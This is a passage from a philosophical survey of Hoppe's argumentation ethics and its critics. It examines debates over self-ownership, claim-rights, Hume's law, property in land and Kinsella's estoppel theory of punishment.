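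Eabrasu tries to account for every debating slave by distinguishing three cases. Some slaves speak with their master's permission, some speak in defiance of him, and others obey his ban and repeat what he wants to hear. Eabrasu says that this last group is not arguing. He holds that a slave who may speak freely for two hours a day acts like a free person during those hours, so she would contradict herself if she denied self-ownership then. But she has only permission, which her master can withdraw, and the rebel has only the courage and physical ability to speak. Both control their bodies enough to argue, but Eabrasu still has to explain why they must also have a right to them. He remarked in 2009 that answering an argument's critics is not the same as endorsing it, and in *Rothbard and Hoppe’s justifications of libertarianism* (2012) he criticised the argument himself.

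A similar case could arise in a libertarian court. Many libertarians, including Rothbard, believe that a criminal may have to work off his debt to his victim. Murphy and Callahan imagine a private judge who tells a convicted man that he doesn't fully own himself at present, and asks him to explain his objections to the verdict. They see no contradiction in this. Van Dun answers that a criminal who refuses to make amends has put himself outside the "law of reason", his name for the norms that arguers must accept, and so can no longer claim to own himself. (In his earlier comment, he said that we may confine a criminal *because* he is a self-owner and therefore responsible for what he did.) However we describe the convict, the judge is arguing with him in earnest while claiming authority over his body. If she is justified, the crime and the evidence justify her. So a person can consistently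 argue with someone while claiming a right to control him, and the claim has to be judged on its merits.

### Claims and liberties

The American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld observed in 1913 that lawyers used "right" for several different things. If Ann owes Ben ten pounds, Ben has what Hohfeld would call a *claim* against her, which is the same fact as Ann's duty to pay him. A person has a *liberty* to do something if he has no duty not to do it. If two strangers notice a coin on the pavement, each is at liberty to pick it up, but neither has a claim to it, so the faster one doesn't wrong the slower one by taking it.

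Dominiak uses this distinction to defend Hoppe. He points out that Ben's self-ownership must include a claim. If he had only a liberty to move his arms, Ann might have a liberty to hold them down, and then he would not own himself in any sense that a libertarian cares about. So when Ann denies that Ben owns himself, she implies that he has no claim against her and that she is at liberty to interfere with his body. Nothing is inconsistent so far. Dominiak finds the contradiction in her act of arguing:

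1. Ann says something that implies that she is at liberty to interfere with Ben's body.
2. By arguing with him, she presupposes that she has a duty not to interfere.
3. If she has this duty to Ben, then he has a claim against her, and she is not at liberty to interfere.
4. So what she presupposes contradicts what she says.

Given Hohfeld's definitions, the argument depends on step 2. Dominiak defends it by saying that arguing is free of conflict, so anyone who wants to settle a question by arguing ought not to use force. He sees that this "ought" may not express a duty. To publish in the Journal of Libertarian Studies, he ought to have sent his article there, but he was at liberty to send it somewhere else. Likewise, Ann might choose not to seize Ben while being at liberty to do so. Dominiak answers that an "ought" is moral if the reasons behind it are moral. Using force on an opponent would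 injure him and replace his judgment with threats, and these are moral reasons not to use it.

By arguing with Ben, Ann shows that she wants the argument to continue and that, for now, she will avoid doing what would end it. She also has a strong moral reason not to injure him, but she would have that reason even if she had never spoken to him, and speaking to him does not show that she accepts it. Similarly, a burglar ought not to hit the owner of the house, both because it would make a noise and because it would hurt the owner, which is a moral reason. By trying to be quiet, the burglar shows that he cares about the noise, but he may not care about the owner's pain.

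Ann would also end the argument by going home, but nobody infers that she has a duty to stay until Ben has finished. If she wants the argument to continue, she has a reason to stay, and she has the same kind of reason not to hit him. Hitting Ben is different from leaving because it wrongs him, but a defender of Hoppe can't assume this, since it is what Hoppe's argument was supposed to prove.

Dominiak discusses a similar objection from a referee, who argues that an author who attacks a journal's editors will not get them to read his paper, but that by submitting it he does not presuppose that they have a claim to read it. Dominiak agrees, but replies that the author does presuppose their claim not to be assaulted. Most authors believe that editors have this claim, but they believed it before they wrote anything, and someone who didn't believe it could still submit a good paper.

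Dominiak also admits that Ann might have a duty that she does not owe to Ben. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which one man promises another to look after the other's elderly mother. On one theory of rights, only the son has a right, because only he can release the other man from the promise. On a rival theory, the mother has a right too, because the duty protects her interests. Dominiak needs the rival theory to say that Ben holds the right that Ann's duty protects.

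Even then, the proof covers only Ann's duty to Ben. Self-ownership is a claim against everybody, which Dominiak compares to a rope that frays into many threads, each a duty that a different person owes Ben. He admits that his argument shows at most that Ann cannot deny her own duty. He adds that the same is true of anyone else who argues with Ben, so nobody can deny their own duty. But Ann could still tell Ben, without contradicting herself, that the king owes him no such duty.

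### What people argue for

In his lecture, Hoppe also argued that people who argue about a conflict want to settle it peacefully, so anyone who denies another person's right to his body acts against the purpose of arguing. Dominiak finds support for this in *The New Rhetoric*, a treatise by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. They say that people who argue have given up relying on force alone and have formed a community of minds "which, while it lasts, excludes the use of violence". This describes a truce that ends when the argument does, and Hoppe cannot accept that limit because he is defending a right that continues afterward.

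One reply is that people argue for many purposes, such as to win, to pass the time, to impress a bystander or to earn a lawyer's fee. A police negotiator may reason with a kidnapper while his colleagues get into position. He gives real reasons and hopes they will persuade the kidnapper, but he doesn't accept that the kidnapper has a right not to be overpowered.

If Hoppe answers that the negotiator isn't really arguing, he is defining "arguing" to include the purpose he wants, and Ann may not be arguing in that sense either. But sincere people can also argue about rights without having a conflict to settle. Two historians, neither of them a slave or a slave owner, may want to know whether Roman slavery could ever have been just. Wanting the truth is also different from wanting peace. A couple can keep the peace by agreeing on something neither believes, and a philosopher can pursue the truth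 about property knowing that doing so will start a quarrel.

Even if Ann does want peace, denying Ben's right frustrates her purpose only if peace depends on his having it. Hobbes thought that people who all keep the right to govern themselves will end up fighting, and that they can have peace only by handing this right to a sovereign. He may have been wrong, but he was looking for peace. To show that he contradicted his own purpose, Hoppe has to show that private ownership is the only way to avoid conflict. This is a claim about how societies work, and Hobbes did not commit himself to it by arguing.

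Even if all arguers shared a purpose, that would give them only a reason not to defeat it, not a duty to one another. A gardener who plants a tree for shade defeats his own purpose if he cuts it down, but he does not owe it to the tree to leave it standing.

### Van Dun's presumption

Van Dun defends Hoppe but calls Murphy and Callahan's main objection "simply true". They had argued that you do not necessarily own something just because you must control it to debate who owns it. Van Dun gives the example that if he stood trial in China, the court would have to let him have a translator, but the translator would not become his property. He also agrees that denying somebody's self-ownership is not in itself a contradiction. In his view, owning a thing means having control of it that you could justify in argument, so no one can tell who owns what just by looking at who needs it.

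Van Dun defends a presumption, like the presumption of innocence, that Ben owns his body until somebody gives a specific reason why he doesn't. He thinks nobody can consistently argue with Ben while presuming the reverse. He imagines two people deciding who owns whom. Each might own himself, each might own the other, one might own both, they might own both jointly, or neither might own anybody. Van Dun expects them to find that only self-ownership stands up to discussion. In an earlier comment, he contrasts a hearing aid with a stomach. It makes sense to ask Ben where he got his hearing aid, but if we ask about his stomach, he can answer that he was born with it, and anyone else who claims it would need a better answer.

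This is a sensible place to start, and it may be the best thing anyone has salvaged from Hoppe's premise. But a presumption only settles who has to give reasons. Murphy and Callahan's theist has a reason to offer, as does someone who supports conscription, and we have to judge those reasons on their merits. Van Dun says that the theist would have to settle God's ownership in an argument with God, because people who claim to represent God cannot prove that they do. That is a fair reason to doubt the theist, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself.

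The option that nobody owns anybody also deserves more attention than van Dun gives it. Kant, whose idea of autonomy Hoppe relies on, denied that a person is his own property. Two people could agree with Kant, believe that it is wrong to hit, threaten or confine anyone, and argue with each other under these rules. Each would have a claim against the other's violence, which is the most that Dominiak's argument could establish, but neither would have an owner's power to sell his body or let somebody destroy it. So even if arguing presupposed a duty not to attack the other person, it would not follow that either person owns himself.

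### Arbitration in place of arguing

Hatim Kheir, a Canadian lawyer, accepts that there is a gap between using a thing and owning it. He does not think that arguing can close this gap, and starts instead from the choice to go to arbitration. In *Bridging the Use-Ownership Gap* (2023), he argues that this choice presupposes principles beyond those Hoppe and Kinsella identified. He deduces from these principles a right of first users to acquire property, and a right of ownership that lasts while somebody else has the thing.

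Arbitration does seem a better place to look for a right. When Ann and Ben ask an arbitrator who owns a bicycle, they already know who has it and want to know who is entitled to it. An arbitrator who always decided for whoever had the bicycle would be useless to them. So they must think that having a thing is different from being entitled to it, and that their question has an answer.

But they need not think that the answer favours the first user. Arbitrators can apply the rules of a trade, a religious community or a socialist state, and the parties may choose an arbitrator for that reason. To show that choosing arbitration commits them to libertarian rules, Kheir would have to show that no other rules could answer the question of entitlement. People can also refuse arbitration, as they can refuse to argue, and someone who prefers to keep the bicycle by force has not made the choice that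 Kheir's deduction starts from.

### From facts about speaking to a duty

Hoppe and his defenders all start from what people do and conclude something about what people owe one another. Hume's law implies that facts alone can't establish that conclusion. The philosopher Gillian Russell has explained why. If Ann has Ben's bicycle, we can keep every fact about the world the same and change only which possible situations count as morally ideal. Whether Ann ought to return the bicycle could then change, but whether she has it would not, so the facts do not guarantee the "ought". Similarly, facts about the past do not entail facts about the future, because the same past could lead to different futures.

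In Hoppe's case, a complete record of Ann's conversation with Ben, including every word and breath and everything each of them believed and wanted, would fit two different moral ideals equally well. Under the first, nobody ever touches another person without consent. The second is the same, except that the town may force healthy adults to carry sandbags when the river floods. Ben has an exclusive right to his body only under the first, so the record does not entail that he has it. Hume's law has exceptions for claims that hold under every ideal, such as "either Ann ought to return the bicycle or she need not". Hoppe's ethic is not one of them, because it is false under any ideal that allows compulsion.

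A moral principle, such as that we owe respect to everyone we reason with, could still make it true that whoever argues with Ben deals with someone who has a right to his body. But then we would have to accept that premise for moral reasons, and could not discover it by examining what speaking involves.

Hoppe replies that his argument stays factual, because he concludes only that nobody can justify a non-libertarian ethic in argument. Eabrasu defends him in the same way, calling the claim that "defending any non-libertarian theory is self-contradictory" purely descriptive. If they are right, Hume's law does not apply, since it allows inferring facts from other facts.

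Whether they are right depends on what "justify" means. It might mean defending a norm in argument without contradicting oneself. Hoppe's conclusion is then factual, but it is true only if Ann contradicts herself. The evidence that she does is that she gave Ben reasons, listened to his, and kept her hands off him. But she can do all of this while accepting only that he controls his own body and that she had better let him for now. So on this reading Hoppe avoids Hume's law but still has no answer to Jones.

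"Justify" might also mean showing that people have good reason to live by a norm. Hoppe's claim that nobody can justify any ethic but the libertarian one would then be a claim about how people have reason to live, and he cannot derive that from facts about arguing alone.

Theodoro (2026), in *Metaethics*, also tries to repair Hoppe's argument, reconstructing it with two concepts he calls monstration and decision. He aims to prove property rights without assuming any value judgment or committing the naturalistic fallacy, by which he means roughly the move from "is" to "ought". Readers can apply Russell's test to any proof of this kind by keeping the facts in its premises and changing the moral ideal. If Ben's right then disappears, those facts did not prove it.

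Yeager thought it better to state the value judgment openly. He believed that economics and other factual studies could support broadly libertarian conclusions when combined with one tame value judgment, against misery and in favour of human survival and flourishing. Hoppe could similarly add the premise that we ought to respect the judgment of people we reason with. Most people would accept this premise, and it would give Ben a real claim against threats and perhaps against the master's cage. But Ann could reject it without contradicting herself, so Ben would have to give her moral reasons to change her mind.

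## How far would the right extend?

Suppose that Ann cannot argue with Ben unless she accepts that he has some right to his body. Hoppe needs a much stronger right, one that lasts after they stop talking, covers Ben's kidneys and fields as well as the tongue he argues with, and allows no exceptions such as conscription. A critic can accept Hoppe's disputed premise and still ask how much of the libertarian ethic follows from it.

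### When the conversation ends

Ethan Waters, one of the commentators in Liberty, accepted that people must in some sense own themselves in order to argue. But he said a person might own himself while he argues and be a slave in all other respects, just as people must eat to live but don't eat all the time. Timothy Virkkala made a similar point in the symposium. A man who prefers a diamond to a glass of water today may prefer the water when he is dying of thirst, so we cannot infer from what Ann values while arguing what she will value at other times.

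Hoppe replied that a proof doesn't stop being valid when somebody finishes proving it. Block (2011), in *Rejoinder to Murphy and Callahan on Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, gave the example of Pythagoras's theorem. Ashbach (2021), in *Limited Self-Ownership*, explains why this answers the wrong objection. Waters was saying that Ann concedes that Ben has temporary self-ownership, not that her concession is temporary. Similarly, if a parking permit is valid only on Tuesdays, it is still true on Wednesday that the permit is valid on Tuesdays, but nobody can use it to park on Wednesday.

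In *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic*, Murphy and Callahan imagined a collectivist who thinks that people may generally do as they like with their bodies, but that the government may draft them if an enemy invades. He argues for this without forcing anyone to do anything during the debate. A defender of Hoppe might object that nobody could justify the draft to soldiers at the front, who are in no position to debate. Murphy and Callahan compared this to a man thrown out of a cinema for yelling at the screen, who complains that nobody can justify a ban on talking because the ban stops him from arguing about it. But people can debate the ban before the film starts, just as they can debate the draft before a war.

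Block replied that the ushers do not contradict themselves, because they say nothing. That is true, but officers who marched a conscript away without a word would not contradict themselves either. Block also made a bolder claim, that a man who has argued even once can no longer consistently violate anyone's rights. He accepted that a mute who had never argued with anybody, in speech or writing, could commit "all the mayhem he wants" without contradicting himself. But taking something for granted in one activity does not bind a person for life. A chess player accepts that he may not move his opponent's pieces during a game, but he can move them once it is over.

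Suppose a defender insists that whatever arguers must accept while they argue, they must accept always. This reasoning proves too much:

1. Ann cannot argue with Ben while she is attacking him.
2. So, by arguing, she accepts that she ought not to attack him.
3. What she accepts by arguing holds at all times, so she ought never to attack him.
4. But she also cannot argue with Ben without communicating with him.
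5. So, by the same reasoning, she ought to communicate with him at all times.

Nobody thinks Ann must talk to Ben all the time. If she may stop communicating when the conversation ends, we need some other reason why she may not then attack him. As we saw with Dominiak's argument, the moral reason against hitting Ben does not come from arguing with him.

Hoppe's better answer to Waters is that people who argue about a conflict also want to avoid future conflicts. This explains why they should look for a rule that will still hold after the argument ends. But the collectivist is also proposing a rule for the future, and he may be willing to live by the outcome of the debate.

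### Kidneys and feet

Murphy and Callahan thought Hoppe had shown, at best, that nobody can consistently deny that an opponent owns his mouth, ears, brain and other organs needed for debate. Legs are not needed, since the physicist Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and argued at the highest level. So a collectivist could say without contradiction that it is right to force a healthy person to give a kidney to a sick one, since nobody needs two kidneys to argue.

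Block answered that if you cut off your opponent's foot during an argument, you also assault his brain, because his nerves carry the pain there and he can't go on arguing. That may be true if you do it while he is speaking, but the collectivist could be proposing an operation under anaesthetic next week, after which the donor can resume the debate. Ashbach adds that cutting off a foot doesn't physically invade the brain, so Block seems to be stretching the libertarian idea of aggression. Ashbach also points out that someone can deny that Ben has an absolute right to his foot without thinking that other people may cut it off whenever they like.

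Eabrasu replied that Hoppe defines self-ownership as ownership of the whole body. Ashbach thinks Hoppe cannot settle the matter by definition. Hoppe claims his opponents contradict themselves, so he may use only premises they must accept, and they need not accept his definition.

Hoppe called the objection silly, and in his lecture he accused the critics of confusing the physiology of arguing with its logic. He was asking which parts of a body each person can justify as his own, not which organs people need in order to talk. He compared this with economists' distinction between labour and land, which is not physiological either. When Ann argues with Ben, she deals with a separate person whose body has visible boundaries, and he took possession of all of it before she could have.

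This is a better reply than Block's, since it would be odd to treat Ben as a brain and a mouth, with the rest of his body merely attached. But Hoppe has changed his reason. He had said that arguers have a right to their bodies because they must be able to reach their conclusions independently, which covers Ben's brain but not his spare kidney. He now includes the kidney because Ben had it first, which is also why he gives Ben the field. The collectivist can agree that the kidney is a natural part of Ben's body and that Ben had it first, but deny that this settles who should have it now.

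Hoppe says that to deny Ben's ownership of his whole body is to advocate "conflict and bodily clash". The collectivist can reply that she is advocating a rule about kidneys. People would clash over it only if somebody refused to follow it, and the same is true of Hoppe's rule. Most of us think her rule is bad because of what it would do to the people it picked out, but this does not make it contradictory.

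### Fields and tools

Hoppe's older argument for property in external things was that nobody with a right to control only his own body could live, and therefore argue. Friedman replied in Liberty that many property systems keep people alive. One of his examples is the ethic discussed earlier, under which people own half their waking hours. In another, people must spend all their time working for others, but defending the ethic counts as work, so its supporters can argue for it all day without breaking it. He also pointed out that every society that has lasted a generation has kept people alive long enough to grow up and argue about philosophy.

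Friedman thought he had found Hoppe's mistake. Hoppe began with the claim that an ethic must allow people to live, moved to the claim that it must do the best possible job of letting them live, and concluded that people must accept his own form of libertarianism. Only the first claim has anything to do with being able to argue.

Steele gave the example of a hunting tribe that allows its members limited rights over game but never lets anyone own land or an animal outright. He added that in many societies, people got their private property from rulers, not by homesteading. The tribe is relevant despite Hoppe's usual reply that no empirical evidence could count against his proof, because his own premise was that people could not survive without a right to acquire things. A tribe that survives without private land is evidence that this right need not extend to land.

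Yeager asked how Hoppe would answer a sincere socialist who believed that government ownership would make everyone more prosperous and offered to prove it from economics and history. If Hoppe said that the socialist was wrong about the facts, he would be relying on those facts and not on the logic of argument. If he said that the facts made no difference, mankind would have to forgo great happiness because of a point about what people presuppose when they talk. Hoppe would presumably give the second answer, and it is not absurd to believe that people have rights whatever the consequences. But those who believe this usually give a moral reason, such as the respect we owe each person.

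In his reply to the symposium, Hoppe also argued that nobody can consistently allow homesteading for some things and forbid it for others. Suppose Ann says that people may own tools but not land. When Ben fences a field, she owns nothing she could rightfully use to stop him, because she owns only her tools and her own rule does not let her use them to acquire land. If she interferes anyway, Hoppe says, she is claiming control over something she never homesteaded. But Ann can walk across the field without claiming to own it, while denying that Ben does. Her walk interferes with his property only if the field is already his, which is what they disagree about.

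Hoppe also argues that there will be endless conflict if anyone who comes along later may take a field without its first user's consent. That is a good objection to a rule that always gives the field to the latest arrival, but few people have proposed one. A village might instead redistribute its fields by lot every seven years. Everyone would know who may plough which field, and nobody would need the permission of people who have not been born. Or the first user might keep the field and pay a yearly rent to neighbours who have none. Unlike these rules, homesteading needs no village council to run it, and the first user of a field has nobody to quarrel with. This is a reason to prefer homesteading, but people who prefer the lottery are not contradicting themselves.

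Even some sympathisers think that Hoppe's argument does not establish full ownership. Kheir believes it establishes a first user's absolute right to possess a thing, but calls it "an enduring problem" to prove that people own what they do not currently possess. Showing that Ann may not pull off the coat Ben is wearing does not show that the coat is still his after he has left it on a train. Under a rule that gave everything to its present user, Ben could argue in his coat undisturbed but would have no claim to it once he had taken it off.

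The argument may also give people a right to too much. Block discusses a case from the philosopher Roderick Long in which a poor man tells a rich man that he will soon be too weak to continue their debate unless the rich man feeds him. If arguing gives people a right to whatever they need to argue, the poor man seems to have a right to the food. Block answers that a rich man who does nothing and says nothing cannot be guilty of a performative contradiction, but by that reasoning a silent thief would not be guilty of one either. Hoppe could answer that arguers have a right only to what they possessed beforehand. But he cannot derive this restriction from what arguing requires, since the poor man needs a meal to argue more than the rich man needs his second house.

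### Rights with limits

Most critics of Hoppe have offered counterexamples one at a time, but Ashbach sorts them into kinds. In some, such as the draft and the half-day of work, people have rights over themselves only at certain times. In others, such as the kidney, they have rights over only certain parts of their bodies. Andrew Young suggested a third kind, in which each person owns a share of himself, and others can overrule him if enough of them combine their shares.

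Ashbach finds the same mistake behind all the cases that Hoppe fails to exclude. Hoppe assumes that either a thing has one owner, who decides everything about it, or nobody has any right to it. Lawyers usually think of property as a bundle of rights that several people can divide between them. For example, a tenant may live in a house, the landlord may sell it, and a neighbour may have a right of way through the garden. Ashbach's principle is that rights may depend on the situation. At most, Ann has to accept that she and Ben have the rights they need for the argument they are having, and she can consistently believe that they lack those rights in other situations.

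His general counterexample is any ethic that requires people to pursue a given end, such as the common good or the kingdom of God. Under such an ethic, Ann may not use her body for whatever she likes. But if arguing with Ben would persuade him to work for the same end, the ethic requires her to argue, so she would be arguing because she does not fully own herself.

Ashbach reaches this result after making Hoppe's argument as strong as he can. He supposes that Ann is conscientious and would not use her voice unless she thought she had a right to. By speaking, she then shows that she believes she has a right to speak, but not that she believes Ben has a right to listen. To show that as well, Hoppe would need the principle that conscientious people never take part in someone else's unauthorised use of a thing. Ashbach's counterexample is a security guard who hears an intruder on a private telephone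 network. The guard ought to order the intruder off the line, and he has to use the line to do it. He takes part in the intruder's unauthorised use of the network by speaking to him, yet does nothing wrong.

Some defenders have replied that critics give no reason to believe in these alternatives. Kinsella objected that nobody can just posit that God owns everyone, and van Dun complained that Young had offered no argument for his shares. Ashbach rightly answers that the critics don't need to show that the alternatives are true. Hoppe claims that every rival to his ethic leads its supporters into contradiction, so one consistent rival is enough to refute him, even if that rival is false.

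Hoppe could appeal to independence and say that Ben cannot judge Ann's reasons for himself if other people may tell him what to do with his body. But a juror judges for himself while under such orders. The court makes him attend, decides where he sits, and may forbid him to discuss the case at home, yet the procedure depends on his reaching his own verdict. So even if arguers must leave each other free to judge, they need not accept that either has an unlimited right to his body.

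Block weakens Hoppe's conclusion when he defends it against Murphy and Callahan's theist, who believes that God owns us all. He says that temporary control is enough for Hoppe's argument, and that a convict whose jailer lets him speak is using a body that is "on loan". If God owns us, our bodies are still somebody's property, so anyone who uses his body to attack property contradicts himself. But a socialist who thinks that the community owns all land and lends people somewhere to live also believes in property. Block's version of the argument therefore refutes only those who think that nobody may own anything.

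Rothbard's argument by elimination also does not allow for limited rights. Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, objects that Rothbard's case against partial self-ownership treats all obligations as unlimited. Someone who owes his town one day a year of mending roads can do as he pleases on the other days without asking permission.

Hoppe and his followers accept at least one limit on self-ownership, because they believe criminals lose some of their rights even though they can still argue. Ashbach says they therefore have to show that only aggression can limit self-ownership. They could answer that a criminal loses his rights by his own act, so the loss is a consequence of breaking the principle rather than an exception to it. They would then need to explain why attacking somebody should have that consequence.

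### Punishing an aggressor

Stephan Kinsella's explanation, which he first published in 1992 and which Hoppe praised in the lecture, extends the search for contradictions from what people say to what they have done. He took the idea from the legal principle of estoppel, which prevents people from asserting in court what their own earlier conduct contradicts. Suppose a painter starts on the wrong house. The owner notices, brings him a drink, and asks when he will finish. He cannot then refuse to pay on the ground that he never ordered the work. Kinsella (2023), in *A Libertarian Theory of Punishment and Rights*, applies this to a criminal who objects to his punishment:

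1. By attacking Ben, a mugger shows that he thinks it legitimate to use force on people without their consent.
2. If he objects when Ben or Ben's agents punish him, he is saying that it is wrong to use force on people without their consent.
3. So he cannot consistently object.
4. Punishment needs justifying only when the person who receives it objects.
5. So Ben may punish him, in proportion to the force he used.

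Kinsella defends step 4 by pointing out that punishment would need no justification if wrongdoers always consented to it. Proportion matters because a man who slapped someone can hardly object to being slapped, but he can consistently object to being hanged.

Most theorists start with people's rights and work out what force they may use to defend them. Kinsella reverses this order, so that "justifying punishment itself defines and justifies our rights". For him, if Ben may use force against people who attack him, he had a right not to be attacked. Dominiak, Wysocki and Wójtowicz (2023), in *Dialogical Estoppel, Erga Omnes Rights, and the Libertarian Theory of Punishment*, separate this ambitious argument from a narrower one, which takes rights for granted and explains only how far an aggressor loses his own. They note that the ambitious argument depends on further assumptions, mostly Hoppe's.

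Step 1 assumes that people approve of what they do. But many muggers know that mugging is wrong and do it for the money. A mugger who repents can say without contradiction, "I was wrong to hit you, and you would be wrong to hit me." Step 4 assumes that only the mugger's objection matters. But a pacifist who has never hit anyone can also consistently object to the punishment. If her reasons are good, they are still good when the mugger repeats them, even though he is badly placed to do so.

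The argument also assumes that we know who used force first. This is usually clear when somebody has attacked a person's body, but less so when the quarrel is over land. If Ben fences a field that his neighbours regard as common, they may say that he used force first by keeping them out, and so cannot object when they push the fence over. We can't tell who is estopped until we know whose field it is, so Kinsella's argument cannot by itself extend Ben's right to cover the field.

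Kinsella defines a right as a claim that people may legitimately enforce, and he uses this definition against sceptics about rights. He argues that anyone who doubts Ben's right must doubt that Ben may enforce it, and therefore already assumes that using force requires justification. Ashbach answers that a sceptic can ask for a reason to believe in rights without making any moral complaint about force. He adds that philosophers have long recognised some rights that nobody may enforce.

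Dominiak and his colleagues ask whether a bystander may punish the mugger too. The mugger might protest that he never attacked the bystander. Following the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, they reply that the victim had never attacked the mugger either, yet the mugger attacked him. They conclude that the mugger has lost his rights against everybody, up to the extent of his crime. Rothbard thought punishment was a matter between the criminal and the victim, and Kinsella, who meant his theory to fit Rothbard's, mostly writes as if he agreed. Even if the mugger has no consistent objection to being punished by the bystander, we might still think that a stranger whom the victim never asked for help had no business hitting the mugger.
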